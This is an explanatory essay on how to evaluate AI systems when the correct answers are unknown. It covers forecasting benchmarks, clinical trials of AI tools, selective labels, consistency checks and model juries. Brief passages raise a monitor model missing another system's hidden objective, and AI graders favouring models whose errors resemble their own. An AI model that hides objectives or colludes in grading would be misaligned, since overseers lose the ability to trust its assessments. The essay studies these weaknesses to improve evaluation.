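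The correct answers already exist, though, and they can reach the system, for example through its training data when the knowledge cutoff is uncertain or the researchers apply it loosely. Li and colleagues treat every question settled from 30 June 2025 as unseen by the models, but they list later cutoffs for three of their four Claude models, including one in January 2026. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, were more careful. The developer of their model, Qwen3, had published no cutoff, and the model's answers about its cutoff were inconsistent, so they tested it only on events after April 2025, when the developer released the weights.

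Searching the web is riskier still. Chandak and colleagues draw on a critique by Paleka and colleagues, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which explains that restricting a search to old pages does not work reliably. A newspaper can turn a match preview into a match report while keeping the original date. The order of search results can also give away an outcome. If an obscure candidate wins an election, search engines may rank old articles about that candidate higher, so even a system that reads only articles written before the vote gets a hint.

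To measure how often searches reveal the answers to forecasting questions, Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had settled. Even with date filters, the new results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. A researcher who relied on the filters could have concluded that a system was excellent at forecasting when it had looked up the answers.

Wang and colleagues try to prevent such leaks in FABench, a set of 287 questions that they ask as if it were 1 July 2026. Half of each set of search results comes from an archive of pages captured before that date. An AI reviewer reads each page in the other half without seeing the question or the answer. It withholds pages that contain later information or whose timing is unclear. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

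The researchers then had the reviewer re-examine 3,087 pages with more effort. This time it judged that 14 pages (0.5%) it had previously passed disclosed later information. If leaks were spread evenly at that rate, an agent that read 20 such pages for a question would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one leak. The true rate may be higher, because the second review could have missed some of the same leaks as the first.

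FABench reports a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √BS), where BS is the Brier score. Always answering "50%" scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The best five agents, including ones running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 57 to 58. The best agent's Brier score was about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, the leading agents did about as well as the market. But on roughly a quarter of all questions, agents did worse on average than the constant forecast. Their mistakes included trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements and applying correct evidence to the wrong case.

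Careful screening cannot correct a biased choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues found that every major forecasting site has too many questions about American politics, and that each also has its own speciality, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. Selecting only settled questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose researchers in 2026 include the question "Will this minister resign before 2030?" because it has already settled. A "no" would not be final until 2030, so unless the minister has died, a forecaster can infer that the answer is almost certainly yes without knowing anything about politics.

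Each new model also has a later training cutoff, which leaves fewer past events that it could not have learned about in training. An easy alternative is to tell a model to ignore everything it knows after a certain date. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Simulated ignorance fails*, which found that this instruction does not reproduce genuine ignorance. People have a similar problem when they know who won an election and try to recall how likely the result had seemed. A model told to ignore the result could still give more weight to the considerations that favoured the winner, and a reader might find nothing suspicious in its reasoning.

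### Predicting the results of research

Forecasting the result of an experiment requires knowing the science, so it is closer to the judgements people want from AI systems than forecasting a football match. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues published an early test of this kind, BrainBench, in 2024. Participants read two versions of the summary of a neuroscience paper, one with altered results, and choose which is real. The language models tested were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human neuroscientists.

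That is a large lead, but the task is easier than forecasting an experiment. The models chose between two finished summaries, so they did not have to think of the possible results themselves, and they may have noticed that somebody had altered one of the summaries. The test also used only published papers, so it left out failed experiments that nobody wrote up.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed forecasters two methods for the same AI research task and asked which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. One forecaster was a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on about 6,000 earlier comparisons and that could look up papers. The results to be predicted came from papers published after GPT-4.1's training cutoff. On pairs of natural language processing methods, the trained model was right 64% of the time and experts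 were right 49% of the time, which is about chance.

The experts' score makes this test unusually relevant, because the system made useful judgements on questions where specialists could not. But the result depended on the extra training. The strong general models of the time did no better than guessing, even when they could look up papers in the same way. The trained system was right on 77% of all the published comparisons but only 64% of a set of unpublished ideas. The unpublished ideas may have been harder, or the system may have learned patterns specific to published papers.

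A laboratory that uses such a system to choose experiments can also test it by running a random sample of the laboratory's own proposals, including some the system ranked low.

### Long-range and counterfactual judgements

Almost all of these results concern the near future. Metaculus's spring questions settled within five months and ForecastGym's within about two weeks. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Forecasting further ahead is harder even for the best people. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

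In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7%. If infections do not halve, that outcome will fit an answer of 14% almost as well. Suppose one forecaster answers 7% to every question of this kind, another answers 14%, and the true chance is 7%. It would take about 200 questions for the expected gap between their average Brier scores to reach twice its standard error, the usual minimum for ruling out luck. We may never learn even the one outcome because, as the system pointed out, the United States does not routinely measure how many people catch colds.

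A record on short-range questions may also not show which long-range forecaster to believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts disagreed sharply about the chance of a global catastrophe this century. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on 38 of the shorter-range questions, which had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well. Two AI systems could likewise have equally good records and give very different answers about 2100. Testers who cannot wait that long can look for contradictions among a system's long-range forecasts, but consistent forecasts may still be wrong.

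Many decisions depend on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that the Institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In that test, a good record on ordinary questions did not extend even to a closely related kind of forecast. Experts told Alexander that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but that they expected gradual improvement.

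A correct conditional forecast may still mislead a policymaker. For example, a recession could both help the Democrats win and make a crash more likely. The risk of a crash would then be higher if they won, even if their victory did nothing to cause one. A policymaker wants to know what difference the victory would make, which depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened if the election had gone the other way.

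Suppose a system forecasts next year's crime rate in each of 200 cities under two policing policies, making 400 forecasts. Each city adopts one policy, so testers can score only 200. If cities with rising crime tend to choose the stricter policy, the system's accuracy in those cities is weak evidence of how well it forecast that policy's effects in cities where crime was not rising. If the cities choose at random, the scored forecasts for each policy are a random sample of all the system's forecasts for that policy. Testers can then estimate the average accuracy of the unscored forecasts and compare the predicted difference between the policies with the actual one. They still cannot check the forecast for any particular city under the policy it did not adopt.

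## Clinical trials and follow-up of systems in use

A radiologist who sees nothing suspicious in a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, cannot confirm that verdict the same day, because doctors don't take tissue samples from women whose images look normal. A missed cancer may be discovered months later. Medical researchers deal with this by running randomised trials. They choose at random which patients' doctors will use an AI system, then count what happens to the patients in each group. This can show which group fared better even if nobody knows the right answer in every case.

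### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Software randomly assigned each woman to a group after a radiographer had taken her images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer could influence the assignment.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which two radiologists read every examination in the control group, as European guidelines recommend. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, could display marks on suspicious areas, but they decided for themselves whether to recall a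 woman for further tests. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, which helped to stop the better readers from ending up in one group.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
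| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and took 44% fewer readings. Laboratory examination of tissue confirmed these cancers. But this result alone does not show how many cancers the radiologists missed, because women who were not recalled had no tissue examined.

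The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rate was 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

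It does show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, about one extra for every 2,800 women screened. The top of the confidence interval, 18%, is just inside that margin.

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of missed ones, because some develop after the screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. Randomisation should spread the undetectable cancers about equally between the groups, so they don't favour either method, but they make a difference in missed cancers harder to see. If the Swiss figure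 holds in Sweden, radiologists in the control group overlooked about 29 visible cancers out of 93 interval cancers. A margin of 20% on all 93 would then permit about 19 more overlooked cancers, an increase of nearly two thirds.

Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Most of that gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Some might have been found at the next screening, when they could have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

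The evidence on whether AI finds more harmless cancers is mixed. The two groups had the same small number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the least likely to progress. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which tend to grow slowly. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, since most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could test this, because if AI mainly finds cancers earlier, fewer should be found in the same women next time.

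### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult, a language-model tool, in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' health. AI Consult uses the older model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds.

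The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine but are not doctors, while another 51 worked without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family doctors decided whether treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had used the tool. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed.

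Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the clinics contributed unequally to the groups. The largest clinic provided 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

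The clinicians' records did improve with AI. When the panel rated 2,000 of them, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the recorded diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be only in the writing. Better decisions may also make little difference to patients who would have recovered anyway.

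An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), relied mainly on doctors' ratings of records. It covered 39,849 visits and compared those to clinicians who had the tool with those to clinicians who did not. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its staff were co-authors. Doctors who rated a random sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. GPT-4.1 was also used to rate visits, and its ratings showed larger reductions of 19% and 22%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

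A benchmark of written cases could not have revealed this gap between better records and patients' health. A trial tests the system on the patients who come to the clinic, using the notes their clinicians write, however incomplete, and it includes the consequences of acting on the system's advice. The control group also matters, because a 2% failure rate is hard to interpret until researchers know how often treatment fails without the system.

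### Results for the person and the system together

Clinicians could overrule the AI system in both trials, so neither trial measured the accuracy of the system alone. In MASAI, radiologists had instructions to recall women with the very highest risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. In the Kenyan trial, the panel reviewed a sample of 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice to be at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about a fifth of those cases and partly in 57%. A trial can find little benefit from a system whose advice is usually good if clinicians often don't follow it fully.

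Clinicians can also accept bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of the Kenyan tool. The model made harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 such recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes.

People's behaviour also changes with practice. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of AI-group visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes the tool flagged. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers among the first 80,000 women but 29% more over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had become used to the program, though chance could also explain the rise.

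Researchers can study the system separately by running it without showing anyone its verdicts. Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics, did this for the clinicians in the control group of the earlier study. Researchers can then compare the verdicts with what later happens to the patients, whose care the system did not influence. The clinicians' decisions still affect which outcomes the researchers see.

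### When the verdict determines which outcomes people see

In ordinary cancer screening, further tests soon reveal a false alarm, but a missed cancer becomes known only if it is diagnosed later. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision about a case determines whether anyone learns the truth about it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) and related work by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) examine the standard example, which is bail. Researchers can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person.

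This can make an algorithm look safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records, but a judge notices in court that 300 of them seem likely to flee and jails them. Of the 700 released, 70 flee. An algorithm trained on those outcomes would put the risk at 10% for all 1,000. If 40% of the jailed defendants would have fled, the true risk is 19%. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that a model trained this way learns about people whom a human has already selected.

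Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Both bail studies used these facts to compare algorithms with judges, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, works as follows:

1. Researchers take the most lenient judge, who has released, say, 900 of 1,000 defendants. They know what happened to all 900.
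2. The algorithm ranks those 900 by risk, and the researchers remove the 200 it considers most dangerous, as if it had jailed them.
3. They compare the remaining 700 with the defendants released by a stricter judge, who let out 700 of a similar 1,000. If 50 of the algorithm's 700 failed to return and 80 of the stricter judge's did, the algorithm chose better.

The method cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. It also assumes that the algorithm would have jailed the 100 defendants whom that judge jailed.

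De-Arteaga and colleagues instead fill in some of the missing outcomes. If experts would consistently jail a defendant, they assume that releasing that person would have ended badly. Any mistake the experts share therefore carries over into the results. Experts may also agree for reasons unrelated to risk. In New Hampshire, for example, the law may bar people arrested for murder from release before trial.

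Other methods, like the earlier estimates for unchecked cases, rely on recorded details and fail if judges act on something nobody recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) allows for such unrecorded information and gives a range for an algorithm's performance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives ranges in some cases, and a single figure only under stronger assumptions.

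Checking a random sample is the most reliable correction, but it is not always practical. A screening service could offer an extra scan to a random sample of women with normal results, but it would need a very large sample to find many missed cancers. A court could hardly justify releasing a random sample of defendants it thinks dangerous. A research funder can check more easily, by rerunning some of the studies that an AI system accepts as well as those it flags as doubtful.

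### Cost, delay and replaced systems

The MASAI trial needed about 100,000 women because fewer than two in a thousand develop an interval cancer. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend their trial. Large samples are expensive, and waiting for outcomes makes trials slow.

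Developers may replace a system before the results of its trial are published. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara and published its count of interval cancers in 2026, almost five years after the first women enrolled. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version therefore looks at least as good at recognising cancers, but the comparison does not show how radiologists would respond to its scores.

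Lång and colleagues planned to store the MASAI mammograms so that researchers could test later versions of the AI system against the trial's outcomes. This is much faster than a new trial, but it brings back the selective labels problem. If a new version flags a woman whom nobody recalled, and she is not later diagnosed with cancer, researchers cannot tell whether it raised a false alarm or found a slow-growing cancer.

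Health services can also keep counting interval cancers after they adopt a system. Without a control group, however, they may not notice for years that it has become less reliable. At MASAI's rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year with AI would expect about 16 interval cancers. If the true rate rose by half, it would expect about 23, which is still roughly within the normal variation for one year. The clinic would also have to wait up to two years to count them.

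All these methods work only if mistakes have effects that somebody eventually notices. If an AI system wrongly concludes that another system has no hidden objective, the error may have no visible effect during a trial. Researchers could then count the same number of failures in both groups even if one group's assessments were much worse.

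## Tests that need no answer key

An AI system may contradict itself even when its mistakes never have a visible effect. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a vaccine against some disease will exist by 2050 and, when asked the opposite question, a 60% chance that it will not. The two chances must add up to 100%, so at least one forecast is wrong. A tester can know this without waiting until 2050 or knowing anything about vaccines. Researchers call this kind of test a consistency check.

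A bettor could profit from the contradiction. Someone who trusted both forecasts would think 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the vaccine exists by 2050, and also for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not. The bettor sells that person both tickets for 1.20 and pays out 1, because exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor gains 0.20 whatever happens. But the check does not show which forecast is wrong, or whether both are. If the chance of a vaccine is really 40%, the first forecast is 20 points too high and the second is right, but if the chance is 10%, both are badly wrong.

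When a system gives yes-or-no verdicts, its contradictions show the minimum number of mistakes it has made. Suppose it judges 1,000 claims and, separately, the negation of each one, and in 100 of these pairs it gives both the same verdict. Exactly one verdict in each of those 100 pairs is wrong, so at least 5% of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong. In each of the other 900 pairs, the two verdicts are either both right or both wrong, so the system's accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

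Consistency checks can show that a system is unreliable but not that it is reliable, because a false belief can be consistent with other beliefs. A physicist in 1880 could have answered every question about the luminiferous aether without contradiction, even though the aether does not exist.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

The chess program Leela Chess Zero evaluates positions on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It plays far better than any person, so nobody can check its evaluation of a difficult position. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, instead looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value. For example, playing the only legal move cannot change who is winning. Rotating a board without pawns makes no difference either, since only pawns must move in a particular direction.

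| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation changed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Leela was nearly always consistent, but in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), at least one of its evaluations was badly wrong. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

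When Leela searched eight times as many continuations, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the positions that had produced the largest contradictions. It found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did, so a tester who checks only random cases may badly underestimate how many a targeted search would find.

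The researchers ran similar checks on forecasts by two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the totals were off by more than 20 points in 53% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 11% for GPT-4. A harder check used Bayes' rule. The chance that events A and B both happen should be the same whether it is calculated as the chance of A times the chance of B given A, or as the chance of B times the chance of A given B. GPT-4's two results differed by more than 4 points in 59% of cases. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the serious contradictions that the researchers found when they reworded questions.

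Consistency checks can also cover bail decisions, even when a defendant is jailed and nobody can see what they would have done if released. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, then made some of the records worse, for instance by adding earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. The researchers attribute the low rate to the small number of facts in each record, which makes it easy to follow a simple rule. The model could follow such a rule consistently and still make bad bail decisions.

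### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

If consistent forecasters also tended to be accurate, testers could use consistency to choose between systems long before any outcomes were known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, studied this with ten kinds of check and a measure of how much a bettor could be sure of gaining. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the measure is

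V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is zero when p and q add up to 1. For the two 60% forecasts it is about 0.04 instead of 0.20, because in this version the price moves against the bettor as the bets grow. V is also higher for contradictions about near-certain events. Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, and forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%. Both pairs are ten points away from 100%, but V is about 0.01 for the first and 0.06 for the second.

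The researchers tested forecasters built on eight language models and compared their consistency with their Brier scores once the outcomes were known. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. With all ten checks combined, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at only 0.38 and 0.55.

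Some checks were much more informative than others. One good check tested whether the chance of one event, times the chance of a second event given the first, equalled the chance of both. Results on this check correlated with the Brier score at between 0.69 and 0.92. Testing whether the chances of an event and its opposite added up to 100% worked fairly well on questions from forecasting sites, but on questions generated from news articles the more consistent forecasters were slightly less accurate. A forecaster that answers "50%" to everything passes this second test but fails the first, because its answer for both events happening should be 25%.

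Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation therefore gives a tester some reason to prefer the more consistent of two systems, but little reason to believe any particular forecast. They also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers will be able to see whether consistency predicted accuracy several years ahead.

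### Making forecasts consistent

Removing contradictions from a set of forecasts does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini forecast several related questions, then adjusted its answers so that a bettor could not profit from contradictions between them. This improved consistency on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy, as measured by the Brier score.

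Making forecasts consistent can make some of them less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system says that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, and the smallest adjustment that fixes this changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it less accurate.

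One way to make related forecasts more consistent is to train a small language model to read the reasons behind them as well as the numbers, and then revise them all. A test of this method used 1,587 ForecastBench questions and started from the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system that could search the web. Those original forecasts were still quite inconsistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 100%, but the squared gap from 100% averaged 0.047, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points.

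| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "a likelier event needs a higher forecast" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model told to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were less accurate than averaging ten runs. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasons from their trained model, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from combining evidence the system found while answering different questions. The trained model had also learned from the outcomes of earlier questions, so its success does not show that a developer could improve forecasts in a field where no outcomes are available.

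### Agreement between models

People often ask several AI systems the same question and trust the answer more if the systems all agree. This agreement is weaker evidence if the systems tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ² (the average squared size of an error around its mean), and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the judges' average error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

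m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 count as only 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding more barely helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. If all the judges lean the same way on every question, even this figure is too high, because averaging doesn't remove a constant bias.

Unanimity can be weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose ten judges are each right about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes were independent, only about one unanimous verdict in a million would be wrong. Now suppose that on half of the questions they all take their answer from the same source, which is right 80% of the time, and on the other half they judge independently, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A unanimous verdict is then right only 82% of the time, hardly better than a single judge,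 because nearly all the unanimous mistakes come from the shared source.

To find out how similar models' mistakes are, researchers have to allow for accuracy. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a standard measure that corrects for this:

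k = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

In the example, pairs of the ten judges agree on 84% of questions, so k is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. The researchers' version, called CAPA, also accounts for the models' confidence and does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

One study compared the mistakes of 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result does not show how similar the mistakes of today's leading systems are. However, squared errors were also correlated (0.62) in Li and colleagues' more recent forecasts. If judges' errors were as strongly correlated, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1.6 independent judges.

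Similarity also affects grading. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key, each grader gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble each other, but the partial correlation between similarity and marks, controlling for accuracy, was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Using a grader from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors are independent of those of the system it grades.

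### Juries that look for faults

Several judges can still do much better than one when they search for faults instead of voting on a verdict. Wang, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) on Hard2Verify, the set of 200 competition solutions in which experts had marked every step. Each AI juror first read a solution alone and listed the faults it found, giving the step number and evidence for each. The jurors then discussed their lists under an AI moderator that could see the discussion but not the problem or the solution.

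The score is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that a jury flags and the share of correct steps that it accepts. Anyone can download and run the open-weight models in the table.

| Jury | Best single member | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four others | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| The same jury without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Five large open-weight models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Five small and medium open-weight models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
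| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |

Adding weaker jurors barely helped GPT-5.4, but the other juries improved a lot. The improvement from combining three runs of gpt-oss-120b is perhaps the most surprising. Each run missed faults that another run found, though runs of one model might seem likely to make the same mistakes.

Majority voting lost this advantage. If three jurors each find half of the faults independently, together they find 87.5% of them, but a majority finds only 50%. Wang and colleagues found that majority voting flagged only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps and scored 9 to 26 points below the discussions. Combining all the jurors' lists captured most of the benefit, and for two of the six juries in that comparison it scored higher than discussion did.

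Combining the jurors' lists cannot recover a fault that every juror misses. The jury with GPT-5.4 missed 13% of the wrong steps, and about 22% of the steps it flagged were correct. The researchers know these figures only because experts had already marked the solutions. If a jury found no faults in a solution to an open problem, its users would not know how many it had missed.

### Ranking models by their criticisms

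Marro and colleagues propose a way to rank models in the post-comprehension regime, when people can no longer set and mark the tests. They call it Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. It asks people to check only disputed steps, never a whole answer, and it works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. All the other models look for errors in that answer, or for a flaw in the question. If one valid criticism turns up, the organisers drop the question.
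3. The other models answer the questions that remain.
4. The author of the question either accepts each answer or criticises it. A criticism must identify something that a person can check without understanding the whole answer, such as a counterexample, a step that does not follow or a missing step.
5. The author and the answerer can argue about the criticism for up to five turns each. The models not involved in the dispute then vote on it, and if they are not unanimous, people decide.
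6. The answerer wins if no criticism of its answer succeeds. The author wins if one does, or if the other model could not answer. Disputes that nobody can settle do not count.

Marro and colleagues ran this test with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question in each area, for a total of 352 questions, and the models made 2,464 attempts to answer them. The human adjudicators had postgraduate degrees in mathematics or computer science and spent about 90 hours on the disputes.

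Nobody has to say how hard the questions are, because a statistical model estimates this from the results. The chance that a model with answering strength β wins on a given question is

1/(1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here α is the average difficulty of the author's questions, and δ is how much harder or easier this question is than that average. A model wins half the time when its strength equals the question's difficulty, and 88% of the time when its strength is 2 higher. The researchers estimate all the values together from the record of wins and losses.

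Four recent models ranked highest: DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-3.5 ranked last. The ranking correlated at between 0.82 and 0.85 with rankings from three mathematics competitions written by people. The fitted values also predicted 92% of the results on held-out questions, compared with 65% for a guess based only on how often answerers won overall. But the eight models ranged from one released in 2022 to the best of late 2025, and almost any sensible test would put those in roughly the right order. Reliably ordering the top four would be more impressive.

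More encouragingly, the rankings hardly changed when the researchers replaced the human adjudicators with a single AI model, even if it was GPT-3.5. That model could answer few of the questions itself, but it could still rule on narrow disputes about them. If people are in a similar position with future systems, they may be able to settle disputes about work they could not have done or checked as a whole.

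### Surviving criticism and being correct

An answer survives if these critics find no error that these adjudicators would accept. That is a much weaker standard than being correct, and the results do not show how many surviving answers are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. Good critics expose 15 of them, so 85 answers survive, of which 5 are wrong. Poor critics expose only 5, so 95 survive, of which 15 are wrong, and the system looks more accurate even though its answers are the same.

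The same problem affects the ranking model. If an answer survives criticism, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed a mistake. Both explanations predict the same result, so Marro and colleagues gave up trying to estimate skill at writing questions separately from skill at criticism.

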